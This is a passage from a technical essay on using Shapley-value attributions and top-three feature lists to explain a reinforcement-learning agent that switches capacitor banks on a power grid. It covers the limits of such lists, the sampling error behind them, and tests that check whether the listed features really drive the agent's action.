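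Neither approach is causal in the everyday sense, although software often calls the marginal one "interventional". A causal Shapley value asks what the policy would do if someone set the known features by hand and the rest of the grid responded:

$$v(C)=\mathbb{E}\big[f(X)\mid \mathrm{do}(X_C=x_C)\big].$$

Suppose a capacitor bank's status completely determines a nearby voltage. The table gives the share of credit for the status and the voltage, in that order.

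| The policy reads only | Marginal | Conditional | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| the bank's status | 1, 0 | ½, ½ | 1, 0 |
| the voltage | 0, 1 | ½, ½ | ½, ½ |

Switching the bank changes the voltage, so the causal approach gives the bank's status credit even when the policy reads only the voltage. Forcing the voltage does not switch the bank, so the voltage gets no credit when the policy reads only the status. The causal approach needs a model of what affects what. Most applications lack one, but a power engineer can supply it from the network's equations. Beechey and colleagues warn that attributions from the usual kinds of Shapley value do not reveal causal mechanisms. The marginal approach always assigns zero to features a policy ignores, but they consider this less valuable in practice because most trained models use every input to some degree.

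Correlation also makes rankings depend on chance differences in training. If 24 voltages are always equal, a policy that puts all its weight on one of them behaves exactly like a policy that spreads the weight over all 24. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when features are collinear, no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete at once. The proof assistant Lean has checked the proof. Suppose one of two equally good models relies more on Bus 16 and the other relies more on Bus 17. Any ranking that puts the two buses in the same order for both models misdescribes one of the models. An operator could therefore see the top three change after routine retraining even though the agent still switches the same banks at the same times.

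Grouping near-copies removes the need to rank them. With the neighbouring voltages as one entry, the attributions for the invented decision are +0.48 for the neighbourhood, +0.12 for Bus 17 and +0.10 for the bank's status. These three entries now cover 87.5 per cent of the absolute attribution. But the tap changer, the only sizeable influence against the action, drops to fourth place, so a fourth entry or a separate line for opposing features is still worthwhile.

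*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that feature-by-feature attribution fails for some very simple functions with just one group of correlated features, and that attribution to groups succeeds. Grouping also makes the computation easier. Treating 24 voltages as one player leaves 14 players and 16,384 subsets, few enough to evaluate exactly for a network as small as the grid agent's.

The Shapley value of a group treated as a single player can differ from the sum of its members' values. If an output needs three conditions together, each has a Shapley value of 1/3, so two of them sum to 2/3, but those two treated as one player get 1/2. The designer has to pick one method and state which was used.

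### Five conditions and three entries

A list can cover most of the attribution and still omit something essential. Suppose the agent switches a bank on only if five conditions hold, including a low voltage at Bus 17, a bank that is off and a tap changer with no steps left. The output is 1 if all five hold and 0 otherwise, and none holds in the baseline. When the conditions are added one at a time, the output stays at 0 until the last is added, so the last condition receives the full attribution of 1. Each condition is last in a fifth of the orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/5.

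The attributions of any three conditions sum to 0.6, so a top-three list covers 60 per cent of the total. Yet knowing only those three gives an output of 0, the same as knowing nothing. The choice of three is also arbitrary, because five equal scores allow ten different lists, and the order of the columns in the data may determine which one the operator gets.

Raising the coverage threshold does not solve this. When $n$ conditions must all hold, a list of $n-1$ of them covers $(n-1)/n$ of the attribution, or 95 per cent for 20 conditions, but still gives an output of 0. If $n$ is large enough, such a list can meet any threshold below 100 per cent and still leave the output at the baseline.

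The scores are the same if any one of the five conditions is enough for the agent to switch. The first condition added then gets all the credit, so each again has a Shapley value of 1/5. One entry would be enough here, whereas the earlier policy needed all five. Since the two attribution vectors are identical, no rule based on the vector alone can choose the smallest sufficient k for both policies.

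The missing information is in the interactions. For features $i$ and $j$, the quantity

$$\Delta_{ij}(C)=v(C\cup\{i,j\})-v(C\cup\{i\})-v(C\cup\{j\})+v(C)$$

measures how far their joint effect differs from the sum of their separate effects when the agent already knows $C$. The Shapley interaction index averages it over subsets:

$$I_{ij}=\sum_{C\subseteq F\setminus\{i,j\}}\frac{|C|!\,(n-|C|-2)!}{(n-1)!}\,\Delta_{ij}(C).$$

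If all five conditions must hold, $\Delta_{ij}$ equals 1 when the other three are known and 0 otherwise, so every pair has an index of +1/4. If any one condition is enough, $\Delta_{ij}$ equals −1 when none of the other three is known and 0 otherwise, so every pair has an index of −1/4. A positive index means the features complement each other, and a negative one means they can substitute for each other.

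In the toy policy, the low voltage and the capacitor bank's status have an interaction of +0.60, which their Shapley values split evenly. Telling an operator that the low voltage mattered only because the bank was off would be more useful than giving two separate scores. A complete table would be impractical because 37 features form 666 pairs, but a display could show the strongest interaction involving each listed feature.

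For a policy with no interactions, a top-k list works much better. If the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, and the method uses marginal draws, then

$$v(L)=v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in L}\phi_i,$$

and so $v(F)-v(L)=R$. The remainder line then states exactly how far the listed features alone fall short of the full output. For other policies it states only how much credit the list leaves out.

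### The largest entries may not be the best ones

Keeping the largest attributions has a mathematical justification. If a display keeps only k entries and replaces the others with zero, its squared distance from the full vector is $\sum_{i\notin L}\phi_i^2$, which is smallest when the kept entries are the k largest in absolute value. But squaring gives large entries much more weight. In the invented decision, the top three account for 76 per cent of the sum of squares but only 37.5 per cent of the absolute attribution. The list therefore approximates the full vector fairly well but is a poor account of why the probability rose.

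The three features with the largest attributions also need not be the three that best reproduce the action. Suppose the probability of switching rises by 0.60 if the agent knows that either of two neighbouring voltages is low, no further if it knows that both are, and by another 0.25 if it knows the bank is off. Each voltage gets an attribution of 0.30 and the bank gets 0.25. A top-two list names both voltages, which together reproduce a rise of only 0.60 because the second nearly duplicates the first. One voltage and the bank would reproduce the full 0.85, although their attributions have a smaller sum.

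A program could search directly for the best set of three features. There are 7,770 such sets among 37 features, so testing each against 15 background states would take about 117,000 evaluations of a small network. The answer would still depend on the background data, and only experiments can show whether the set holds up when someone changes the features in practice.

### Why this action and not the runner-up

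Even the full attribution vector usually explains the chosen action in isolation, not why the agent preferred it to the alternatives. *Explain Your Move* (Puri, Verma and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the difference with a chess position in which the program Stockfish moves a bishop to b6 and traps Black's rook and queen. White's queen plays no part in the tactic, but removing it changes the value of every move by roughly the same amount, so a method that measures the change in one move's value marks White's queen as important.

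Their method, SARFA, scores features on specificity and relevance. It starts with $Q(s,a)$, the expected return of action $a$ in state $s$, and turns the values into shares that sum to one:

$$P(s,a)=\frac{\exp Q(s,a)}{\sum_{a'}\exp Q(s,a')}.$$

Specificity is $\Delta p$, the fall in the chosen move's share when a piece is removed. If all values drop by the same amount, the shares do not change and $\Delta p$ is zero, as it should be for the queen. For relevance, SARFA recomputes the shares without the chosen move and uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence $D$ to measure how much removing the piece changes them. It sets $K=1/(1+D)$ and gives the piece the score $2K\Delta p/(K+\Delta p)$, which is low if either $K$ or $\Delta p$ is low. On 100 chess puzzles, this score matched the pieces that three strong players had marked as important better than either part did alone. This is evidence that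 SARFA agrees with chess players, which is not quite the same as agreeing with Stockfish's calculation.

The queen's problem can occur on the grid if the attributions explain logits. A low voltage that raises all nine logits by 0.5 has no effect on the action probabilities, but it can still head the list. The remedy is to explain the difference between the chosen action $a$ and the runner-up $b$. With $z$ for the logits, linearity gives

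$$\phi_i(z_a-z_b)=\phi_i(z_a)-\phi_i(z_b),\qquad z_a-z_b=\ln\frac{\pi(s,a)}{\pi(s,b)}.$$

Suppose the voltage at Bus 17 adds 0.50 to each of the logits for the banks at Bus 24 and Bus 12, while the voltage at Bus 25 adds 0.15 to the Bus 24 logit and subtracts 0.10 from the Bus 12 logit. Bus 17 ranks higher when only the chosen action's logit is explained, but it contributes nothing to the difference between the two logits, to which Bus 25 contributes 0.25.

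The logit difference and SARFA can disagree. In the chess position, removing a black pawn on c6 would make a different bishop move, to b4, more attractive without affecting the move to b6. Puri and colleagues treat the pawn as irrelevant and designed SARFA to reduce its weight. A player who asks "why not b4?" would want to know about the pawn. Tim Miller's review found that people tend to explain events by comparing them with an alternative. The logit difference is therefore probably the better guide when an operator has a particular alternative in mind.

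### Influence on the return

An attribution for an action also does not show whether the action affected the result. SVERL, the framework from Beechey and colleagues, separates three targets of explanation. Behaviour is the probability of an action. Outcomes are the consequences of the agent's actions, chiefly its expected return. Predictions are estimates of that return, whether or not the agent uses them.

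For outcomes, $v(C)$ is the expected return if the agent acts on only the features in $C$ whenever it is in the current state, and acts normally everywhere else. In the road-sign example, each action loses one point and reaching the goal earns ten. The sign at the first junction does not affect the return, but a wrong turn at the second junction takes the car off the map. Car A, which uses only the direction, has an expected return at the second junction of 9 if it sees the direction and 4 if it has to guess. The direction therefore adds 5 points to the expected return there, although it determines the car's action equally at both junctions.

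In a small version of the game Mastermind, one feature has attributions of opposite sign for different targets. The agent must find a two-letter code of As and Bs. It guesses AA and learns that one letter is in the right place. According to Beechey and colleagues, this clue has a large positive attribution for the next guess and for the return, because it narrows down the possible codes. Its attribution for the predicted return is large and negative, because it leaves two possible codes, whereas a clue of zero would have left only one.

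Some earlier studies computed Shapley values for the agent's value function, its estimate of future return, and took them to explain how well the agent performs. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) show why this is wrong, using a small grid in which the best move is always north. Knowing either coordinate therefore cannot change the agent's action or its return. Yet in one starting square, the vertical coordinate has a Shapley value of −0.5 for the value function, because the row predicts the distance to the goal.

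For a power grid operator, the attributions explain the agent's choice but not its effect on the outcome. If the banks at Bus 24 and Bus 12 would have corrected the voltages equally well, the reading that decided between them can still head the list of reasons, even though the choice made no difference to the voltages. A second attribution vector for the return would reveal this, but it requires an estimate of future returns for every subset of features. Beechey and colleagues describe a Minesweeper board with 16 squares as the feasible limit of exact calculation. Simulating the chosen action and the runner-up from the current state, then printing the difference in return beside the list, would take less computation.

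People who know the method well can misread it too. In the 2025 paper, Beechey and colleagues report that they had accidentally swapped the contributions of two coordinates in a taxi-driving task in their earlier paper. They had still managed to interpret the swapped values there, by considering only some of the feature combinations that a Shapley value averages over.

### Huang and Marques-Silva's objection

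All of this assumes that exact Shapley values soundly answer a well-defined question. Xuanxiang Huang and Joao Marques-Silva dispute that it is the right question. *The Inadequacy of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) makes the original claim that even exact Shapley values can give importance to features that are irrelevant to a prediction. Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025), in *The Explanation Game*, give an example small enough to check by hand, with two features and four equally likely combinations of their values.

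| Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 0 | 1 | 1.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

Both features equal 1. As long as feature 1 stays at 1, feature 2 has no effect, so feature 1 alone guarantees the output. The Shapley values nevertheless rank feature 2 higher. The average output is 0.75 when neither feature is known, 1 when feature 1 or both are known, and 1.25 when only feature 2 is known. Feature 1 therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes after feature 2, which averages to 0. Feature 2 adds 0.50 if it comes first and nothing if it comes last, which averages to 0.25. A list cut to one feature would keep feature 2, which has no effect here, and omit feature 1.

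The arithmetic is correct, but its significance is debatable. One objection is that Shapley values and relevance measure different things. Feature 2 does change the average output when feature 1 is unknown, and the zero for feature 1 comes from cancellation, so the example violates none of the axioms. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) answers that people have justified Shapley values by claiming that they do show influence on the prediction, and that it is hard to see how any other meaning could avoid misleading a decision-maker. This answer is persuasive for top-k lists, because an operator who reads "primary factor" will take it to mean that the agent's action depended on that feature, and the example shows that this inference can be completely wrong.

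Marques-Silva and colleagues want to keep Shapley values and blame the choice of $v$. They propose setting $v(C)=1$ if fixing the features in $C$ guarantees a similar output whatever values the other features take, and $v(C)=0$ otherwise. In their example, feature 1 then gets a Shapley value of 1 and feature 2 gets 0, as it should.

Under the repair, no feature can get a negative score, because fixing more features can never remove a guarantee. The scores therefore cannot show that a feature counted against an action. If "similar" means that the toy policy's probability of switching stays above one half, the voltage and the capacitor get 1/2 each and the tap changer gets 0, although it lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.66. The repair also does not distinguish between the two cases with five conditions. Each condition still gets 1/5, whether the agent needs all five or any one is enough.

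There is less evidence about how often ordinary models produce such failures. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) acknowledges that the exhaustive method behind the first examples does not scale beyond a few features. Marques-Silva and colleagues later compared their repaired scores with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits. They measured how well the two rankings agreed on the top five features, with most weight on the top three, and found essentially no correlation. This matters to anyone who relies on top-three lists, but it shows only that the two measures differ, not that SHAP was at fault, particularly as the guarantees behind the repaired scores were tested only against sampled inputs. Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2026), in *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution*, still call the use of Shapley values in explanation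 a prime example of provable lack of rigour.

### Attributions and what the agent would do next

Operators also want to know what would happen if a reading changed. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that they cannot reliably infer this from attributions when the model is flexible. The theorem covers SHAP and every other method that is both complete, the paper's term for the efficiency property, and linear, meaning that a feature in a purely additive model gets the same attribution as it would alone.

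Suppose a user wants to tell whether the output rises or falls as the voltage at Bus 17 increases slightly. The user may apply any rule to the attributions. Specificity here is the rule's worst-case chance of being right when the output rises, and sensitivity is its worst-case chance when the output falls. The theorem is

$$\text{specificity}\le 1-\text{sensitivity},$$

and a coin toss already achieves equality. A rule that uses only three of the attributions is one of the rules the theorem covers, so a top-three list cannot do better than the full vector.

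With a single feature, the attribution is the current output minus the average output over the background data. If a policy outputs 0.5 at the current voltage and the background average is 0.2, the attribution is +0.3. Changing the policy's output only at voltages far from the current one can raise the average to 0.8, which makes the attribution −0.3. The output near the current voltage still rises as before, so the attribution alone does not show how the policy responds to a small change. The proof requires background data outside the neighbourhood of interest and a family of models flexible enough to vary there independently, as moderately large neural networks usually are.

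The theorem concerns the worst case over a whole family of models, and a trained policy may not be that case. Bilodeau and colleagues tested this on eight standard datasets, training ten networks on each and varying features by up to 10 per cent of their range. SHAP was close to random guessing, both at finding the direction in which to change a feature and at detecting whether the output was sensitive to it. LIME and simple gradients did better on some of the simpler tabular data, but every method was near chance on images. These results suggest that the problem is not limited to the worst case, although the models were supervised and the result for a grid controller could differ.

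Shapley values correctly compare the current state with a baseline, but they were not meant to predict the effect of small changes. An operator who sees "Bus 17: +0.12" may still conclude that the agent will stop switching once that voltage recovers.

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, reach a related conclusion by asking what an explanation reveals about a function beyond its output. They take all the functions of a given kind that produce the observed output and keep those that also produce the observed explanation. The explanation is informative if the remaining functions form a less complex family than the original set, measured by how well each can fit random noise. By this test, SHAP is uninformative for decision trees in general but informative for shallow ones.

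Their test covers one explanation at a time, whereas an operator may read hundreds from the same agent and learn from the pattern. Still, it suggests that a list could usefully also state how far from the case the explanation holds. Günther and colleagues propose that developers vouch for an explanation throughout a region around the case, or disclose that the model is simple or changes slowly. For the grid agent, this could mean checking that the same features stay at the top of the list when every voltage changes by half a per cent.

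Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct method of deciding exactly what the user needs to know and then querying the model repeatedly. For example, to find out whether the agent would still switch on the bank if Bus 17's voltage recovered to 96 per cent of nominal, a program can enter that value and run the policy again.

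## Whether the three listed features are the three largest

The 37 attributions behind each grid explanation are estimates. KernelSHAP runs the policy on a random sample of feature subsets, so a second run on the same decision can give slightly different numbers. When the third and fourth largest attributions differ by less than this variation, chance can determine which one the operator sees.

### How often two close features swap places

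Suppose the voltage at Bus 16 has the third largest attribution, 0.07, and the voltage at Bus 30 has the fourth, 0.06. Each estimate has a standard error of 0.01, meaning that repeated runs scatter around the true value with a standard deviation of 0.01. If the two errors are independent and normally distributed, the estimates come out in the wrong order with probability

$$\Phi\left(-\frac{0.07-0.06}{\sqrt{0.01^2+0.01^2}}\right)=\Phi(-0.71)\approx 0.24,$$

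where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Roughly one list in four would name Bus 30 and leave out Bus 16.

The standard error falls with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many samples. If the standard error is 0.01 with 80 sampled subsets, the chance of a wrong order changes as follows.

| Sampled subsets | Standard error of each estimate | Chance of listing the wrong feature |
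|---|---|---|
| 80 | 0.010 | 24% |
| 320 | 0.005 | 8% |
| 870 | 0.003 | 1% |
| 2,122 | 0.002 | 0.01% |

The list is more likely to be wrong when several features have attributions close to that of the third. If the features in fourth to eighth place all have attributions of 0.06, at least one of them outranks Bus 16 in 55 per cent of runs with 80 subsets. Near-ties like this are plausible on a feeder where neighbouring voltages sag together.

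The calculation also depends on whether the errors are independent. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, write the variance of the difference between two sampled contributions as

$$\sigma_{ij}^2=\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2-2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{ij}.$$

If the two estimates tend to be too high or too low together, much of the error cancels when the program compares them. With a correlation of 0.5 between the two errors, the chance of a wrong order at 80 subsets drops from 24 to 16 per cent.

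### Eighty subsets for 37 features

Jadhav and colleagues sample 80 of the 137 billion possible subsets for each explanation. Sampling error depends on the size of the sample and the variability of the outputs, so the tiny fraction is not in itself a problem. But 80 is small compared with the number of quantities to estimate. The 37 attributions must add up to a known total, which leaves 36 unknowns, so the regression has little more than two policy outputs for each. If the draws follow the KernelSHAP weights, only about ten of the 80 subsets contain just one feature, so most features never appear alone.

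How much this matters depends on the policy. If its output were a sum of separate effects, one per feature, 80 sufficiently varied subsets would recover every attribution exactly for a given set of background states. Interactions between features make the estimates vary from sample to sample. Jadhav and colleagues do not report standard errors, so the 0.01 in the example above could be too high or too low for their agent.

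By default, SHAP would sample 2,122 subsets for this agent, about 27 times the 80 used. Computing time is hardly a reason to use fewer. Each subset is averaged over 15 background states, so 80 subsets take 1,200 runs of the policy and the default would take about 32,000, which such a small network can complete in well under a second.

The default lasso step could add to the error. It would choose its ten features from the same 80 noisy outputs, so an unlucky sample could drop a feature before the ranking starts. The paper doesn't give the SHAP version or the setting for this step.

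Jadhav and colleagues also do not report how often the top three features change when KernelSHAP runs again on the same state. They did repeat a later step, generating five explanations for each of 15 scenarios to see how much the text's quality scores varied. They describe LIME as less stable across repeated runs and say it occasionally misidentifies the top features, but they give no repeat-run figures for either method. The missing test would take little compute, since 50 repeats on each of 30 scenarios would need 1.8 million runs of a small network. Each repeat would need a new random seed, because a fixed seed makes the list reproducible without making it more accurate.

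The closest measure the paper reports is rank consistency, which is 0.86 under light and normal loads and 0.71 under critical load. It measures how well the ranking of features by attribution matches their ranking by observed influence, which is found by altering loads in the simulator and checking whether the agent changes its action. It does not compare one KernelSHAP run with another, so a lower score could come from sampling error or from a real difference between what Shapley values and the intervention measure. The paper gives no formula for the score, so readers cannot tell how many features rank differently in the two lists.

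Jadhav and colleagues say the fall occurs because several features have similarly high attributions under critical load, which makes the exact order unstable "even when the set of important features is correctly identified". But if the third and fourth features have similar attributions, the instability can also change which three features the language model receives. In the critical test episodes, an average of more than 22 buses started below the voltage limit, so four or more voltages could easily have had similar attributions. Reporting the gap between the third and fourth estimates, with its standard error, would show how serious this problem is.

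### Sampling until the list is settled

A program can keep sampling until the top k features are clear, instead of fixing the number of samples in advance. *SHAP@k* (Kariyappa, Lécué and colleagues, 2023) develops a way to do this and applies it to credit, where US law requires lenders to give rejected applicants the reasons.

The algorithm keeps a confidence interval for each attribution and divides the features into the current top k and the rest. It then finds the lowest lower limit in the top k, $\alpha_h$, and the highest upper limit among the rest, $\beta_\ell$. Sampling stops when

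$$\beta_\ell-\alpha_h\le\varepsilon.$$

With probability at least $1-\delta$, every listed feature then has a true attribution no more than $\varepsilon$ below the true kth largest. The user chooses $\delta$ and $\varepsilon$. The guarantee allows near misses, so with $\varepsilon=0.01$, a list with Bus 30 in place of Bus 16 counts as correct.

The overlap rule needs fewer samples than the simpler rule of continuing until every interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$, because it does not require precise estimates for features that are clearly in or clearly out of the top three. In the example of Bus 16 and Bus 30, with equal standard errors for all 37 features, $\varepsilon=0.005$ and $\delta=0.05$, the simpler rule needs about 13,000 subsets and the overlap rule about 1,500.

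Kariyappa and colleagues compared the two rules on four credit datasets, using KernelSHAP to find the top four features. They set $\varepsilon$ to 0.005 and $\delta$ to one in a million.

| Dataset | Features | Model evaluations, simpler rule | Model evaluations, overlap rule | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 61 | 221,114 | 27,632 | 8.0 times |
| HELOC | 23 | 59,230 | 12,986 | 4.6 times |
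| UCI Credit Approval | 15 | 34,336 | 7,275 | 4.7 times |
| Give Me Some Credit | 11 | 6,883 | 5,593 | 1.2 times |

An estimator that calculates each feature's attribution separately can save more evaluations by sampling only the two features that currently prevent the algorithm from stopping. This reduced the evaluations on German Credit by a factor of 14.2. KernelSHAP cannot do this because it estimates all the attributions together. Even the lowest count in the table is about 70 times the 80 samples that Jadhav and colleagues use, although a one-in-a-million failure rate is far stricter than an operator's display would need.

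The guarantee covers which features are in the top k, not their order. Kariyappa and colleagues suggest running the algorithm for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on if the order matters. Their algorithm also ranks signed attributions, so it would need adapting for the grid system, which ranks absolute values. In the earlier switching example, the tap changer's −0.08 ranked third by absolute value but would rank last by signed value.

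Kolpaczki and colleagues reduce the error in the comparison itself. Their method, Comparable Marginal Contributions Sampling (CMCS), draws one random subset $S$ in each round and measures every feature against it:

$$\Delta'_i(S)=v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S\setminus\{i\}).$$

The average of these contributions over many rounds estimates the Shapley value. One round takes $n+1$ evaluations and yields one contribution for each of the $n$ features. For the grid agent that is 38 evaluations, so a budget of 80 allows only two rounds.

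Using the same subset for all the features should make the errors in their estimates move together, which increases the covariance term and makes the ranking more reliable. Kolpaczki and colleagues present this as a conjecture for games in general, but their experiments support it, since top-k errors fell as they made the features' samples more alike. CMCS also had much lower top-k errors than an older sampling method with almost the same average error over all features, so an estimator's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how well it picks the top three.

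Kolpaczki and colleagues proved a lower bound on the probability that the list is correct to within $\varepsilon$. They also combined CMCS with the stopping rule from SHAP@k, which provides the same kind of guarantee. On ten tasks with k = 5, the combination needed 9 to 25 per cent fewer evaluations than the one-feature-at-a-time version of SHAP@k. For explaining single predictions of a census income model, it needed an average of 14,406 evaluations, compared with 18,464. They left KernelSHAP out of this comparison, saying that it gives no confidence bounds, although Kariyappa and colleagues had derived such bounds from published variance estimates.

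With a fixed budget and k = 3, the improved versions of CMCS mostly performed about as well as KernelSHAP, so changing only the estimator would probably help the grid system little. A stopping rule would probably help it more. Like SHAP@k, CMCS ranks signed values, and Kolpaczki and colleagues leave ranking by absolute value to future work.

Goldwasser and Hooker (2024), in *Statistical Significance of Feature Importance Rankings*, provide tests that do work with absolute values. One procedure starts at the top of a finished ranking and checks whether each feature really exceeds all those below it, stopping at the first failure. Another checks whether the top k features are the right set, whatever their order. A feature that comes out ahead is more likely to have had a lucky error, so the tests take into account that it was selected for winning. When the runner-up is the closest competitor,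 the test comes down to checking whether

$$\frac{\hat\phi_i-\hat\phi_j}{\sqrt{se_i^2+se_j^2}}>z_{1-\alpha/2},$$

where $\alpha$ is the accepted error rate, $se$ is a standard error and $z$ is a quantile of the normal distribution. If the estimates for Bus 16 and Bus 30 equal their true values, the ratio is 0.71. The threshold for $\alpha=0.05$ is 1.96, so the data do not support putting Bus 16 ahead. If the estimated gap stayed at 0.01, it would take about 615 subsets to reach the threshold.

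A program cannot keep adding samples and repeating this test until it passes, because each repeat is another chance of a false result. Goldwasser and Hooker offer two solutions. SPRT-SHAP, which works with KernelSHAP, uses a sequential test that remains valid whenever sampling stops. StableSHAP discards the samples for the two features in dispute and draws a new set that should be large enough to separate them. Both guarantee the correct top k, in order if required, with probability at least $1-\alpha$ and no $\varepsilon$ tolerance. The guarantee assumes that the errors are normal and independent with known variances. KernelSHAP's errors are not fully independent, but the tests still did not exceed their stated error rates in the experiments.

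Those experiments covered five datasets, with 30 inputs from each and 50 runs per input. Whenever the algorithms finished, the error rate was no higher than $\alpha$. Goldwasser and Hooker do not give an overall figure for the saving in samples. With the same number of samples, StableSHAP generally misranked fewer features than ordinary Shapley sampling, partly because it uses few samples on features that are clearly ahead. On one census example, the top feature needed only the initial 100 samples. The total number of samples was similar to SHAP's defaults, so these guarantees are practical for a small policy network, but probably not with 80 samples.

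The results for German Credit give reason to doubt a fixed list of three. For more than a quarter of the inputs, the test could not confirm even the top feature at $\alpha=0.05$. The median number of confirmed ranks was one, rising to two at $\alpha=0.2$. A grid controller's top features may be easier to separate, and the same test could check that for each decision.

The display could then show the result, for example by printing "third: Bus 16 or Bus 30" when the data cannot separate them. Wang, Mase and Egi argue in *Attribution-based Salience Method towards Interpretable Reinforcement Learning* that operators of real systems need reassurance about a controller's intentions. A list that shows a near-tie is less tidy, but it should reassure an operator more than one that gives a different third reason each time.

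### The choice of background states

Drawing more subsets does not remove the error from using only a few background states. Engelhardt, Lange and colleagues, in *Exploring the Reliability of SHAP Values in Reinforcement Learning*, measured this error on six simulated control tasks, one with a lunar lander and five with moving robots. The agents had 8 to 27 inputs and controlled several motors or engines at once.

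For each task, Engelhardt and colleagues collected states from ten episodes of the trained agent. They reduced these to between 1 and 100 background states, by random selection or clustering, and computed attributions for 1,000 other states. They measured how far the results differed from attributions based on 1,000 background states.

When background states were selected at random, the error fell roughly with the square root of their number. Clustering gave smaller errors, and five background states were enough to bring the error well below the normal spread of the attributions. At 15 cluster centres, the number Jadhav and colleagues use, the typical error estimated from the fitted curves was between about 0.02 and 0.06 standard deviations of the agent's action. This supports using 15 centres. However, Engelhardt and colleagues did not count how often the top three changed, and an error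 that is small on average can still reorder two features with similar attributions.

Their result also gives little guidance on which states to use, because both the small background sets and the reference set came from the trained agent's episodes. Jadhav and colleagues instead use states from a random policy. Adding more of these states would make the attributions more precise, but the attributions would still explain the difference from random switching.

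The original pool of 50 states is also small. The simulator draws one load level per episode, so if the 50 states came from a few episodes, they may cover only a few load levels. The paper does not give the number of episodes. One could check this by recomputing the top three with a new pool of random-policy states, then with a pool from the trained agent. Changes between the random-policy pools would suggest that the sample is too small, and further changes with the trained agent's states would show that the list depends on the choice of reference.

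Engelhardt and colleagues also compared each feature's average absolute attribution with the return that remained when they replaced that feature with its average. Replacing features with larger attributions tended to reduce the return more for a swimming robot (a correlation of −0.91), but there was almost no correlation for a hopping one (−0.04). Sampling error is unlikely to explain this second result, because the experiment used 1,000 background states. Replacing almost any one feature made the hopping robot fail.

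They also warn operators who track attributions over time that a change in the sign of a feature's score between two steps doesn't mean its importance has changed. The attributions add up to the difference between the action and the baseline, so when the action jumps, they have to jump too.

### Training a network to predict the attributions

FastSVERL, which Beechey and Şimşek presented in November 2025, uses a network to predict attributions and needs no new samples for each decision. It always produces the same top three features for the same state, so the list would pass any repeat-run test. The list can still be wrong, because the network's approximation error replaces sampling error.

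Beechey and Şimşek checked accuracy on a small version of Mastermind with eight features and 53 states, where they could calculate exact values. The mean squared error fell below 0.01. An error just under that limit would mean typical errors of almost 0.1, more than the third-place attribution in the Bus 16 example, although the actual errors may be much smaller. They also trained FastSVERL on a version with 36 features, close to the grid agent's 37. Training converged reliably, after about 1.2 million updates for the network that estimates $v(C)$ and 0.7 million for the one that estimates the attributions. No exact values were available at that size, so convergence shows only that the second network learned to match the first. A variant that replaces the first network with single sampled states halved the total training time in the small game and avoided passing that network's errors on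 to the second.

The network's raw outputs may not add up to the correct total, so FastSVERL divides the difference equally among the features. This preserves the signed order of the attributions but can reorder a list ranked by absolute value. For example, if two features have raw scores of 0.070 and −0.072 and the correction adds 0.002 to each, the scores become 0.072 and −0.070, and the features swap places.

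FastSVERL's main advantage is that it can follow a policy that is still changing. Beechey and Şimşek trained the explanation networks alongside an agent learning the small Mastermind game, using 1, 2, 10 or 50 explanation updates for each policy update. With one or two, the error rose sharply when the agent's play improved quickly, because the attributions lagged behind the policy. With 10 or 50, the error stayed relatively low. The experiment explained the agent's predictions of its return, not its actions, but a utility that keeps retraining a controller would face the same risk of outdated explanations.

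The explanation networks also need states typical of the current policy, which may be hard to collect if experimenting on a live grid is expensive. Beechey and Şimşek therefore reuse data from earlier policies and weight each example by

$$\frac{\pi(s_t,a_t)}{\pi_t(s_t,a_t)},$$

the probability of the recorded action under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that took it. If the old policy switched on a bank with probability 0.2 and the current one would do so with probability 0.6, the example counts three times. In the small game, the weighting reduced the error in estimating $v(C)$, but fresh data from the current policy still gave better results. Weighting also cannot make up for states missing from the old data, such as load conditions that the earlier controller never met.

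## Tests that change features and watch the agent

Even an exact, repeatable top-three list is only a ranking of attributions. To find out whether the agent's decision depends on the listed features, someone has to change features and run the policy again. A sufficiency test keeps the listed features and removes the others, while a comprehensiveness test removes the listed features and keeps the others. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, defined a score for each test to evaluate explanations of programs that classify text, where the features are words. With $L$ for the listed features, $F$ for all of them and $v$ for the output as before, the scores are

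$$\text{sufficiency}=v(F)-v(L),\qquad \text{comprehensiveness}=v(F)-v(F\setminus L).$$

A good list of features has a low sufficiency score, meaning that the listed features alone nearly reproduce the output, and a high comprehensiveness score, meaning that the output falls sharply without them.

Suppose the list for the toy policy contains the capacitor and the voltage. Removing both lowers the probability of switching from 0.66 to 0, so comprehensiveness is 0.66. Keeping only those two raises the probability to 0.90, so sufficiency is −0.24. Sufficiency is negative because the omitted tap changer was lowering the probability of switching.

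If features don't interact and the method uses marginal draws, the sufficiency score equals the remainder and the comprehensiveness score equals the sum of the listed attributions, so the tests add no information. They are useful when features interact. For example, they distinguish the two five-condition policies that have identical attribution vectors. With three conditions listed, both scores are 1 if the agent needs all five conditions and 0 if any one is enough.

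DeYoung and colleagues computed both scores for lists containing the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of words and averaged the results. They also scored random rankings for comparison. Two of their tasks were judging whether a film review is positive and judging how two sentences relate logically.

| Task | Sufficiency, LIME | Sufficiency, random | Comprehensiveness, LIME | Comprehensiveness, random |
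|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 0.093 | 0.330 | 0.187 | 0.058 |
| Sentence pairs | 0.389 | 0.487 | 0.437 | 0.081 |

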